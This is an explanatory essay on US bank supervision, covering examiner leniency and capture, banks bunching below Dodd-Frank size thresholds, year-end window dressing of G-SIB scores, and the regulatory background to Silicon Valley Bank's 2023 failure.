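Banks that federal examiners had rated much more harshly than state examiners had were more likely to end up in severe distress, which suggests that the federal ratings were not simply too tough. A gap one standard deviation larger was associated with a 40% higher chance of severe distress. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that leniency caused the distress, and in the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) they write only that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective.

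They found that state leniency depended most on the local economy. A rise of one standard deviation in a state's unemployment rate widened the gap by around 50%. State examiners seem to have gone easy on banks to protect local jobs and lending, which is closer to political pressure than to capture, even if nobody told them to do it. Skill also mattered, since states that spent more on training or had more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference, and corruption convictions and rankings of state integrity explained none of the gap.

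Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support corruption as the cause, but this does little to rule out capture, because capture as Stigler described it is mostly legal and convictions measure it poorly. They also used the share of examiners who later found jobs in finance both as a sign of examiners' ability and as a test of whether job prospects made them lenient. States where more examiners made this move were stricter, which could mean that able examiners are both stricter and more employable. State examiners were gentler with larger banks, which pay them higher fees but also employ more people and are harder to understand.

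Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) wrote in an earlier draft that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. They had dropped this claim by April 2013, so their conclusion about capture was much less stable than their finding that federal examiners were tougher. State supervisors disliked the early draft, and their professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers comments. State officials complained that two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks. But FDIC examiners were also tougher than state ones, so loyalty to the Federal Reserve could explain only part of the result.

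### Officials who go to work for banks

The revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate, is a common explanation for capture. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* explains that critics suspect officials who want a job in the industry of acting leniently to get one. The prospect of such a job could also make officials stricter, because enforcing complicated rules teaches them how the rules work, which may make them more valuable to a bank. Researchers call this the "schooling" hypothesis.

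Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, compared two explanations for why regulators move to jobs in the industry, using the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. One is that officials trade leniency for jobs. The other, "schooling", is that banks hire them for their knowledge of the rules. If officials trade leniency for jobs, fewer should leave for the industry when enforcement is strict, but the study found that more left. The researchers call this evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent", because statewide totals cannot show whether one examiner made a deal with one bank. Schooling can also do harm, because it gives officials a reason to prefer needlessly complex rules.

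In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster followed firms that hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after a hire, a firm's leverage fell, and its firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average. Firms that hired from an agency that did not regulate them showed no such change. Shive and Forster think that firms often hire former regulators because they need to reduce risk, perhaps after pressure from the regulator. If so, the hire is a sign that the firm has already decided to be more careful, and may not be the cause of the drop in risk.

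They found little sign that firms received fewer penalties or lower fines in the two years before or after a hire, but they could count only public enforcement. This is a serious limitation, because a study of published penalties would have missed most of the OTS's leniency toward Washington Mutual. The agency's two informal actions against the bank in 2008 were not public, and neither were the good ratings it gave the bank for years.

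Other research also gives little support to the idea that the revolving door makes regulators lenient. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that senior federal regulators who move between government and business enforce rules more strictly than those who do not. Zheng, in *The revolving door*, describes a growing literature that finds either no clear capture effect or the reverse. But Brezis and Cariolle, who studied the 20 biggest diversified American banks, found that the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most valuable knowledge and connections. They argue that this gives those banks more influence than their rivals. Officials could therefore be strict with the industry as a whole while the largest banks still gained an advantage.

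### Deference inside the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised some of the country's largest banks, did not depend on examination fees. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review what it had learned from the crisis. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), staff told him that supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had been less aggressive in finding problems and following up on them. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to take the remark out of his report, and he refused.

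The remark is one person's opinion and does not prove capture. It fits a shared outlook better than an exchange of favours, because a newcomer could learn within three weeks that colleagues do not argue with bankers, but would be unlikely to start seeking a job at a bank so soon. Beim also described a culture too averse to risk to respond quickly to new problems, which would hold back even an examiner who disagreed with the bank. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* criticised him for treating capture as a management problem and for trusting too much in regulators' ability to foresee crises. But better management could at least help examiners like those at Washington Mutual, who had found the problems and needed their superiors to act.

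Congress abolished the OTS. The Dodd-Frank Act required the OCC to absorb its operations by July 2011, as HousingWire's *Senate subcommittee recommends complete dismantling of OTS* reported. The OCC also gets most of its funding from fees on the banks it supervises, and American banks can still choose between a state and a national charter.

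## How banks stayed below the Dodd-Frank size thresholds

An American bank can lighten its duties by moving to another regulator or by staying below the size at which heavier duties start. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added duties at $10 billion and $50 billion of assets, which gave mid-sized banks a reason to limit their growth. Economists broadly agree that banks did so at the $10 billion threshold, but they disagree about what the duties cost the banks and whether borrowers paid for the banks' efforts to avoid them.

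### What changed at $10 billion and $50 billion

Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, described the main changes in Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the bank's research blog. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, explain how the rules measured a bank's size. A bank that crossed $10 billion faced four new duties:

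- *Consumer supervision.* A new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, examined the bank for compliance with consumer law. Its examiners' manual had 924 pages. The agency generally took over after a bank had spent four quarters in a row above $10 billion.
- *Debit-card fees.* The bank could charge shops no more than 21 cents plus 0.05% of each payment, about half the previous average. This rule used assets at the end of the calendar year.
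- *Stress tests.* Every year the bank had to estimate its losses and capital in an imagined recession and publish the results. This rule used average assets over four quarters.
- *Risk committee.* The bank needed a risk committee that included independent directors.

Once a bank reached $50 billion in assets, the Federal Reserve supervised it more closely and applied stricter capital and liquidity requirements. The bank also faced further stress tests and had to write an annual "living will", a plan for winding it up if it failed. The thresholds applied to whole banking groups, so a group could not avoid them by splitting itself into several banks of $9 billion each.

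### Why a step in cost produces bunching

Bunching is an excess of firms just below a threshold compared with what a smooth distribution would show. A simple illustration, with invented figures, explains why it happens. Suppose that crossing $10 billion costs a bank $20 million a year, whatever its size, and that its assets earn 1% a year. The extra assets it needs to break even are:

yearly cost ÷ return on assets = $20 million ÷ 0.01 = $2 billion

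Just below the $10 billion threshold, the bank earns $100 million. At $11 billion it earns $110 million but pays $20 million, which leaves $90 million. Its net earnings stay below $100 million until it reaches $12 billion. A bank that would otherwise have grown to $11 billion therefore stops just short of $10 billion, while one heading for $15 billion keeps growing. On a chart of bank sizes, this produces a cluster of banks just below the threshold and a gap just above it.

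The bank stays below $10 billion mainly because its costs jump at that threshold. If it instead paid $2 million for each extra $1 billion of assets above $10 billion, each extra $1 billion would still add $8 million to its profit, so it would have no reason to stop there.

Banks that avoid the $10 billion threshold don't all stop immediately below it. Deposits arrive and leave unpredictably, so a cautious bank may stop growing at $9.7 billion, and the rules measured size in different ways. Economists therefore look for an unusually large number of banks across a range below the threshold. They compare that number with the number in the same range before the law, or in ranges where no duties change.

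### How banks behaved near $10 billion

Morgan and Yang collected every quarterly observation of a bank with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets, over roughly five years before the Act and five years after. Before the Act, 48% of the observations were below the $10 billion threshold, about what an even spread would give. Afterwards, 77% were. They found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. The share of banks just below the threshold that spent the next four quarters above it also fell, from 15% (25 of 167) before the Act to 7% (16 of 217) after it.

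This is much stronger evidence than Labonte and Perkins's count of banks on either side of various thresholds, which had no earlier period for comparison. Two later studies confirm it. Alvero and colleagues found that before the Act there were 1.09 banks with $10 billion to $11 billion of assets for every bank with $9 billion to $10 billion, and afterwards there were 0.42. They found no bunching at $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers cannot explain the pattern. *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit* (Dhasmana, 2026) tested whether the number of banks dropped abruptly at $10 billion. If the true distribution were smooth, chance would produce a break at least as large as the one in the 2006–2009 data 70% of the time. For the 2012–2019 data, the figure was 0.02%.

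Banks stayed below the thresholds mainly by growing more slowly. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher interest on commercial loans. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) found that banks approaching the $10 billion threshold took in deposits more slowly, held back their investments in securities and earned less on their assets. They then crossed the threshold quickly by buying other banks, which were larger and riskier than the usual acquisitions.

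Banks mostly delayed crossing the threshold rather than staying below it for good. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016, according to Ballew and colleagues. Their growth results are less certain than they appear, because the estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant when each bank was compared only with itself over time.

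### Did borrowers pay?

Bouwman and colleagues found slower loan growth and higher interest rates at banks below the threshold. The rates came from syndicated loans, which several banks share and which go mostly to large companies. Ballew and colleagues looked instead at lending to small businesses and the rates on small construction loans, and found no change in either. They also point out that the banks Bouwman and colleagues studied, which had between $7 billion and $10 billion of assets, increased their lending more slowly than smaller banks but faster than larger ones, so the finding of slower growth depends on which banks they are compared with.

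Dhasmana found that after the Act, banks just above the $10 billion threshold charged small businesses more for loans under a federal guarantee programme, and that these loans were smaller and shorter. She compared the gap between banks on either side of the threshold before and after the law. This removes any difference that already existed, but not one that arose because banks started choosing their side only after the law passed. She also left out the banks closest to $10 billion, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. The evidence that thresholds made credit more expensive is therefore much weaker than the evidence that banks avoided them.

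### Inferring the cost from forgone growth

Banks have a reason to exaggerate the cost of regulation in surveys. One survey that Alvero and colleagues cite, by the magazine Bank Director, put the cost of the Act at 9.9% of annual profits. Another, by the American Action Forum, a think tank, put it at 1.8%. In company accounts, however, spending on lawyers, auditors, staff and similar items did not clearly rise at banks above the $10 billion threshold. But accounts miss some costs, such as holding more capital, and banks that avoided the threshold never incurred the expense.

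Alvero and colleagues therefore inferred the cost from the growth that banks gave up. They used about 40,000 quarterly observations of US banks with more than $1 billion of assets, from 2001 to 2019. They assumed that without regulation bank sizes would follow a power law, a smooth curve on which larger banks become steadily rarer. The data from before the Act fit this curve well. They then estimated how large a cost would produce the observed bunching.

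The calculation turns on the marginal bank, the largest one that still prefers to stop at the threshold. This bank is indifferent between paying the cost and giving up the growth, so the profit it would lose by staying small equals the cost of crossing:

cost as a share of profit ≈ 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d)

Here d is the natural logarithm of the marginal bank's preferred size divided by the threshold. At the $10 billion threshold, Alvero and colleagues put the preferred size at about $11 billion, so d is about 0.095 and the cost is about 0.4% of profit (their precise estimate was 0.41%). At the $50 billion threshold, the marginal bank would have had about $52 billion, which implies a further cost of 0.11% of profit.

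The cost is so low because a bank gives up its least profitable business first. Shrinking from $11 billion to $10 billion cuts a bank's assets by 9%. But in the model it also lets the bank pay less for deposits, which raises the profit on each remaining dollar of assets by nearly 10% and leaves total profit almost unchanged.

A $50 billion bank with profits of 1.6% of assets would pay 0.52% of its $800 million profit, or about $4.16 million a year, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers. ICLE's *Regulatory Tripwires*, a white paper from a think tank critical of thresholds, mistakenly gives this as the cost of crossing the $50 billion threshold alone, which accounts for only about $0.9 million of it. The white paper also counts lost debit-card fees as an extra cost, but the estimation method should already include any cost that made banks stay below a threshold.

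The estimate depends heavily on how quickly profits fall as a bank grows. In the earlier illustration, where every dollar of assets earned 1%, a bank that stopped at $10 billion instead of $11 billion would give up 9% of its profit, close to the higher of the two surveys. That assumption is extreme, since a bank whose last dollar earned as much as its first would have no reason to stop at $11 billion. Still, 0.41% of profit is only about $660,000 a year for a $10 billion bank, which looks low. Federal Reserve economists estimated that the debit-fee cap alone cost banks above the threshold about $10 billion a year in total, although the largest banks must have borne most of it.

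Alvero and colleagues also simulated the wider effects. In their simulation, companies that depend on bank loans lost about 0.02% of their output. Banks above $50 billion gained market share, even though they had the heaviest duties, because medium-sized banks limited their growth and fewer small banks entered the market.

### When the threshold appears or moves

If regulation causes banks to bunch below a size threshold, the bunching should move when the threshold does. A 2018 law and a 2019 rule removed the $50 billion threshold for large-bank regulation and created new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. Jan-Peter Siedlarek and Isabella Wang studied the effects of this change in the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (2026), using data from 2016 to 2023.

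Before the change, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. That share fell afterwards, and banks crossed $50 billion about twice as often. Banks began to bunch below $100 billion, where sizes had been evenly spread, and unusually many were at around $90 billion. The bunching was weaker at $250 billion. Siedlarek and Wang suggest that this is because a bank reaching $100 billion faced entirely new requirements, whereas at $250 billion most of its existing requirements became stricter.

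Some banks still grew past the thresholds. Five crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, and four crossed $250 billion, compared with two before. These numbers are too small to show much, and pandemic deposits and inflation were increasing bank assets anyway. In 2016, Morgan and Yang found no systematic evidence that banks were avoiding the $50 billion threshold, but only a handful of banks were near it at the time. Although each result rests on few banks, the weaker bunching at $50 billion and the new bunching at $100 billion are together hard to explain without the thresholds.

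A much lower threshold gives a larger sample of banks. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages banks to lend throughout the communities they serve, including to poorer borrowers. From 1995, regulators assessed banks with more than $250 million in assets on their lending, investments and services every two years. Smaller banks had a simpler assessment every five years. In *Strategically Staying Small*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Jacelly Cespedes, Jordan Nickerson and Carlos Parra summarise their study of the change. They found that banks bunched below $250 million from 1996 to 2004 but not from 1986 to 1993, and they found no bunching at $150 million or $350 million.

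Banks with between $200 million and $250 million in assets in 1994 had the most reason to hold back. After the change, their annual asset growth fell by 4.4 percentage points relative to other small banks. Banks near the threshold also became 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more likely to reject loan applications from lower-income borrowers, whose borrowing the Act was meant to encourage. The share of very small businesses and the number of patents granted to individual inventors both fell in the counties that bunching banks served. The link to patents is the least certain result because it depends on several steps that the researchers did not observe directly.

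Companies outside banking respond to size thresholds in the same way. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts, gave lighter audit duties to companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. Gao and colleagues (2009), cited by Ballew and colleagues, found that companies took steps to stay below that figure. A company has less control over its share price than a bank has over its assets, so firms can manage a measure even when they don't fully control it.

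### Year-end window dressing

A bank that limits its growth to stay below a threshold gives up profit all year. If the regulator measures size on a single day, the bank can instead shrink for that day and grow again afterwards.

Since 2016 the world's most important banks have had to hold extra capital according to a score based on 13 indicators of their size, complexity and links with other banks. Regulators sort the scores into buckets. Moving up a bucket raises a bank's capital requirement by 0.5% to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, or €5 billion to €10 billion for a bank with €1 trillion of such assets. Banks report the year-end values of the indicators.

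*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) uses confidential data on 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022. Banks cut back at year-end for many reasons, including holidays, taxes and other regulations. To isolate the effect of G-SIB scores, the paper compares banks close to the edge of a bucket, which could gain most from a lower score, with banks further away. The two groups behaved similarly before 2016, but afterwards those near an edge reduced their derivatives at year-end significantly more.

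The scoring system accounted for year-end reductions of about €30 trillion in the face value of privately traded derivatives, around 5% of the global total and about half of the year-end fall. These derivatives make up only 6.67% of a bank's score, but reducing them can still be worthwhile for a bank near a threshold. The results for repos, a form of short-term secured lending, also suggested a reduction but were less reliable.

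Window dressing also changed how much capital banks had to hold. Garcia and colleagues, whose study Naylor and colleagues review, recalculated the scores of EU banks using figures from neighbouring quarters. They estimated that between 2014 and 2020 up to 13 banks had lower requirements because of the year-end fall, and that three avoided the list of important banks. The scores are relative, so a bank that can quickly shed derivatives may gain at the expense of a retail bank that cannot.

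The Basel Committee, which designed the scores, has also found that banks window-dress to lower them. The Institute of International Finance, an industry association, told the committee in response that the possibility was remote because individual indicators correlate little with the overall score (IIF, 2024). That may be true of a typical bank, but it does not explain why banks near the edge of a bucket behaved differently from the rest.

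### Is avoidance a failure?

A bank that stays small to avoid regulation may be doing roughly what the regulator wants. Jeremy Stein, a former Federal Reserve governor whom Morgan and Yang quote, compared capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax on size, and thought they might restrain large banks better than a fixed limit. If a $300 billion bank would do more damage by failing than a $240 billion one, a bank that stops at $240 billion has reduced the risk, whatever its motive. Siedlarek and Wang also expect stricter rules for larger banks to cause some bunching below the thresholds.

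The argument is much weaker at $10 billion. Banks of that size do not threaten the financial system, and several of the duties protect customers or lower shops' costs. Customers of a $9.9 billion bank need as much protection as those of a $10.1 billion bank. According to ICLE, the debit-fee cap has also encouraged financial technology companies to work with banks below the threshold, which can charge higher fees. The activity therefore continues outside the cap. Mergers weaken the argument further, because a bank that waits below the threshold and then buys a large, risky competitor has not stayed small.

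Avoidance did the most harm under the Community Reinvestment Act, whose purpose was to increase lending. Window dressing, in which a bank shrinks only around reporting dates, cannot be defended as reducing risk, because the bank is just as large and risky for the rest of the year. Its temporary withdrawal can also disrupt markets.

### Remedies

*Smaller steps* reduce what a bank gains by staying just below a threshold. The 2019 rule replaced one large step with several smaller ones, and bunching moved to the new thresholds. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), proposed in March, would also use smaller steps for the surcharge, the extra capital that the most important US banks hold. The surcharge now rises in steps of half a percentage point, and the new steps would be a tenth of a point, according to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *US Banking Agencies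 Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). The wider package would also cut the average surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%.

Making the surcharge steps smaller does little to discourage window dressing. Suppose a bank can cut its score by a fifth of the width of a bucket. If the surcharge changes by half a percentage point between buckets, the bank has about a one-in-five chance of dropping a bucket and lowering its surcharge by that amount. If the buckets and steps are five times smaller, the same cut lowers the surcharge by a tenth of a point every time. The average reduction is the same, but every bank now has a reason to try, not only those just above a threshold.

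*Averaging over time* deals with window dressing more directly. If a bank cuts its derivatives by €1.2 trillion only at the end of December, a year-end reading falls by the full amount, but an average of 12 month-end readings falls by €100 billion. If the cut lasts five of the year's roughly 250 working days, a daily average falls by about €24 billion.

The leverage ratio provides some evidence that averaging works. EU banks could report it from quarter-end figures, while some other countries required daily averages. Studies reviewed by Naylor and colleagues found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere.

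In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed basing its scores on averages and saw benefits in using daily values, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework* (2024). Its 2025 assessment still used year-end figures. The Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal also includes averaging. Banks have argued about how often to measure. The IIF opposed both daily and monthly averages in 2024. In a 2026 letter, SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, American trade associations accepted monthly but not daily figures for derivatives. By 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was preparing its final rule, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

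Measuring size by average assets cannot stop a bank from staying below a threshold all year. The Dodd-Frank stress tests used average assets over four quarters, and banks still bunched below $10 billion.

*Several indicators* can bring in a risky bank that is below the main size threshold. Under the 2019 rule, a bank with $120 billion of assets gets the same duties as one with $250 billion if it has at least $75 billion of short-term wholesale funding. This makes the rule harder to avoid, since a bank has to stay below every threshold to keep its lighter duties. A single score that combines the indicators is easier to game, because a bank can lower whichever indicator is easiest to change, as the derivatives figures suggest.

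*Discretion to designate* replaces a fixed threshold with regulators' judgment. Dodd-Frank allowed a council of US regulators to place individual nonbank financial firms under stricter supervision if their failure could threaten the financial system. The council designated four and later released all of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*. A firm cannot avoid designation by staying just below a set size, but it can try to persuade the officials who decide. Regulators can also use discretion alongside a fixed threshold. American banks with less than $10 billion in assets can use a simpler capital rule, but Labonte and Perkins note that regulators may refuse it to a small bank they consider too risky.

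## Silicon Valley Bank and the raising of a threshold

A bank that wants to grow past a regulatory threshold can ask lawmakers to raise it. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked Congress to raise the $50 billion asset threshold above which the Dodd-Frank Act imposed stricter rules. Congress did so in 2018, when SVB, which served mainly technology companies and their investors, had just passed $50 billion. SVB grew to more than $200 billion before it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve has since reviewed its supervision of the bank twice, and the reviews reached different conclusions about whether the lighter rules contributed to the failure.

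### The lobbying and the law

Becker and several other bank executives wanted the threshold at $250 billion. According to Mother Jones (2023), he told senators that the stricter checks would cost millions and divert money from lending to small businesses. He said SVB did not need the checks because it had a "low risk profile" and "strong risk management practices". Over the next three years the bank spent more than $500,000 on federal lobbying, according to Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Bank's President Pressed Lawmakers for Weaker Banking Regulations* (2023). The Intercept (2023) found that a firm that had lobbied for SVB since 2009 first approached the FDIC in 2018, though the filings do not list the subject.

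SVB got the higher threshold it wanted, but other banks had asked for it too, and nobody can say how much SVB's own lobbying mattered. Becker's complaint about cost is also hard to check. Alvero and colleagues later estimated the cost of the $50 billion threshold at only about $0.9 million a year for a bank of that size, though their method may underestimate it.

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of May 2018 exempted banks with $50 billion to $100 billion of assets from Dodd-Frank's extra requirements for large banks. Between $100 billion and $250 billion, it let the Federal Reserve decide which requirements to apply, and the Federal Reserve dropped several of them, as the Congressional Research Service explains. It did this in its 2019 tailoring rule, which sorted large banks into four categories by size and other signs of risk. SVB later entered Category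 IV, the lightest. Federal Reserve staff compared the two sets of rules for a bank with SVB's business:

| Requirement | Old rules | Category IV |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve stress test | Every year | Every two years |
| Bank's own stress test | Every year, with another at mid-year | None |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full version | None, unless short-term wholesale funding reached $50 billion |
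| Bank's own liquidity stress test | Every month | Every quarter |
| Unrealised losses on bonds available for sale | Reduced the bank's capital | Bank could leave them out |
| Living will for the whole group | Required | Not required |

Banks with less than $250 billion in assets had been subject to the full liquidity ratio and the treatment of bond losses only if they had at least $10 billion of foreign exposure. SVB's foreign exposure reached that level in 2020.

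In July 2018 the Federal Reserve also raised the asset size at which a bank moved to its large-bank supervisors from $50 billion to $100 billion. It later concluded that this change had delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years.

### Growth through the tiers

Siedlarek and Wang found that some banks bunched below the new $100 billion threshold, but SVB grew past it. SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited money they had raised from venture capital investors. Fortune (2023) reported that the bank had grown to $220 billion by early 2022.

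While SVB was below $100 billion, about eight people supervised it for the Federal Reserve. Most came from teams for regional and community banks. The hours examiners spent on SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. One of their usual measures of funding also made the bank look safer than it was, because it counted most ordinary deposits as stable, even very large accounts that deposit insurance did not cover. Examiners gave SVB's liquidity the top rating every year from 2017 to 2021.

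SVB moved to the large-bank supervisors in February 2021, but the stricter rules depended on its average assets, which did not pass $100 billion until June. Averaging makes it harder for a bank to avoid the rules by shrinking briefly at the end of a quarter, but it also delays the rules for a bank that is growing fast. A bank with assets of $70 billion, $85 billion, $105 billion and $130 billion at the end of four successive quarters has an average of $97.5 billion, so it stays in the lower tier although it is already 30% above the threshold.

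Averaging cost only about four months in SVB's case. The transition periods that followed were much longer:

- *January 2022.* SVB began sending monthly liquidity reports and became subject to the rules on capital planning.
- *July 2022.* It had to meet new standards for managing liquidity and run its own liquidity stress tests.
- *Late 2023.* It would have had to meet a lighter version of the liquidity coverage ratio, because its short-term wholesale funding passed $50 billion in December 2022.
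- *2024.* It would have taken its first Federal Reserve stress test. The rules gave it until January 2023 to prepare, and the Federal Reserve tested Category IV banks only in even-numbered years.

Under the old rules, the first of those stress tests would have come in 2020.

Supervisors could have watched SVB more closely as it approached the $100 billion threshold. Staff later said that senior officials had not wanted them to "pull forward" the large-bank standards. The Federal Reserve had no plan for the handover, so it built the new team after the bank had crossed the threshold. The team asked for 12 more people in March 2021, got approval in June, and issued its first ratings in August 2022, about a year and a half after the crossing.

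### How the bank failed

SVB put most of its new deposits into securities, many of them long-dated bonds, while interest rates were very low. An existing bond loses value when rates rise, because new bonds pay more. Take a ten-year bond that pays $1.50 a year on $100. If market rates rise to 4.5%, its value today is:

ten yearly payments + final $100, all discounted at 4.5% a year ≈ $11.90 + $64.40 = $76.30

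An owner who waits ten years still gets the full $100, but a bank whose depositors want their money back may have to sell at $76.30. In 2022 rates rose sharply and the technology industry slowed, so SVB's bonds lost value just as its customers were drawing down their deposits.

The bank's own measures had shown the danger. SVB had breached its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers responded to a breach by changing the model's assumptions about the bank's deposits, and around the same time they removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. Managers slowly arranged some extra funding and switched to milder test assumptions. The studies of Basel II had found that banks reported less risk when they were short of capital, and SVB's managers did something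 similar with tests meant mainly for their own use.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of capital. Deposit insurance normally stopped at $250,000, and *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, for a total of about 85% of deposits. By comparison, Wachovia, another large American bank, lost about $10 billion of deposits over eight days when it failed in 2008. California's regulator closed SVB on 10 March, and federal authorities then protected deposits above the insurance limit.

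SVB did not test in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, and it lacked the arrangements needed to do so when the run began. Better preparation would probably not have saved the bank, but it could have made the failure more orderly.

The run was fast in large part because many depositors were technology firms with the same venture capital investors, so they heard the same warnings and withdrew together. Contrary to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, an analysis for the 2026 review found no evidence that social media had fuelled the run, since 96% of the related activity appeared after the failure was inevitable. Investors could still have warned each other by phone or in private messages.

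### The Barr review

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked for a review three days after SVB closed. Staff who had not supervised the bank wrote it, using internal records and interviews with colleagues. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warned that the staff had the benefit of hindsight and had finished in less than seven weeks. The *Executive Summary* put the bank's directors and managers first among the causes of the failure. It also blamed supervisors for underestimating the bank's problems and not making the bank fix the ones they found, and the tailoring rule and a softer supervisory stance for weakening supervision.

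SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. According to the full list published by the Federal Reserve, at least 13 concerned technology, data or information security, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest rate risk. Supervisors issued that one in November 2022, four months before the bank failed. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) also criticized supervisors for being "plenty assertive" about the wrong risks.

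Supervisors were slow even when they found the right problem. In November 2021 they issued the six liquidity findings and considered rating the group's governance as deficient. They decided they didn't have enough support for that rating, because the previous team had rated SVB satisfactory only a few months earlier. They issued the first downgrade in August 2022, then spent more than seven months drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement on what the bank had to fix. SVB failed before they delivered it. The OTS had similarly recorded hundreds of problems at Washington Mutual while giving it a good overall rating.

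The review linked some of this hesitation to a change that began under Randal Quarles, who was vice chair for supervision until October 2021. Staff repeatedly said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more proof before criticising a bank. In 2021, for example, supervisors told SVB to expect a memorandum about its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it. Black had warned that officials would retreat in this way when they lacked political backing. The number of Federal Reserve supervisors also fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

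The interviews are only limited evidence that the change of culture had an effect, though a letter to the Federal Reserve published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) treats them as confirmation. There was no written policy for supervisors to hold back, and staff who had been slow to act had a reason to blame their superiors. According to the review itself, the effect on SVB was difficult to judge.

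### Would the old rules have saved SVB?

Much of the argument concerns the liquidity coverage ratio:

liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows expected in a 30-day crisis

A bank subject to the full liquidity coverage ratio needs a ratio of at least 100%. Federal Reserve staff estimated that SVB's ratio was 91% in December 2022, a shortfall of about $8 billion, and 83% in February 2023, a shortfall of about $14 billion. They estimated that it was 102% to 103% throughout SVB's last year under the lighter version, which counts only 70% of expected outflows and does not apply separately to the bank inside the group.

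The answer therefore depends on SVB's foreign exposure, which would have determined which version of the ratio applied. The reviewers admitted that SVB might have kept that exposure below $10 billion to avoid the heavier rules, much as many banks had stayed below the asset thresholds. It would then have faced only a less stringent version, which it would probably have met.

Even a ratio of 100% would not have covered the run. The February shortfall implies expected outflows of about $80 billion over 30 days ($14 billion ÷ 0.174), but SVB was facing withdrawals of more than $140 billion in two days. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the ratio was not necessarily designed to catch problems like SVB's, and that it treated some of the bank's assets and liabilities relatively favourably.

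The old capital rules would have made little immediate difference either. They would have counted losses on bonds available for sale, which would have lowered SVB's main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still above the 7% it needed including the standard buffer. Those bonds had cost $28.6 billion, while the group had about $212 billion of assets. The old rules would still have ignored losses on bonds that the bank said it would hold to maturity.

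The extra stress tests would probably have missed the main risk, a sharp rise in interest rates. The Federal Reserve's severe scenarios in those years assumed a deep recession with falling rates, which make existing bonds more valuable, so SVB could have done well. The old rules would also have made the bank design scenarios around its own weaknesses, and the reviewers thought this might have helped. But managers who changed their assumptions after failing a test were unlikely to choose a scenario that exposed those weaknesses.

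The case for the old rules is stronger if it rests on how they would have changed SVB's behavior before 2023. SVB would have come under large-bank supervision about three years earlier. If the full liquidity coverage ratio had applied, SVB would have had to publish it every quarter, and a figure below 100% would have alarmed investors while there was still time to raise capital or sell bonds. The review said only that SVB "may" have managed itself differently, and the evidence supports little more than that.

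Other critics blame the rise in interest rates. The American Action Forum argued that inflation and the Federal Reserve's own tightening mattered, and that the review was wrong to blame the 2018 law instead. According to PYMNTS, Becker told senators that rates had risen faster than in any 12 months for almost 40 years, and that supervisors had rated SVB well on liquidity, capital and market risk as late as August 2022. He also pointed out that American banks together had more than $620 billion of unrealised losses at the end of that year. But most of those banks survived, so any explanation of the failure must also include SVB's unusual depositors and its decision to drop its hedges.

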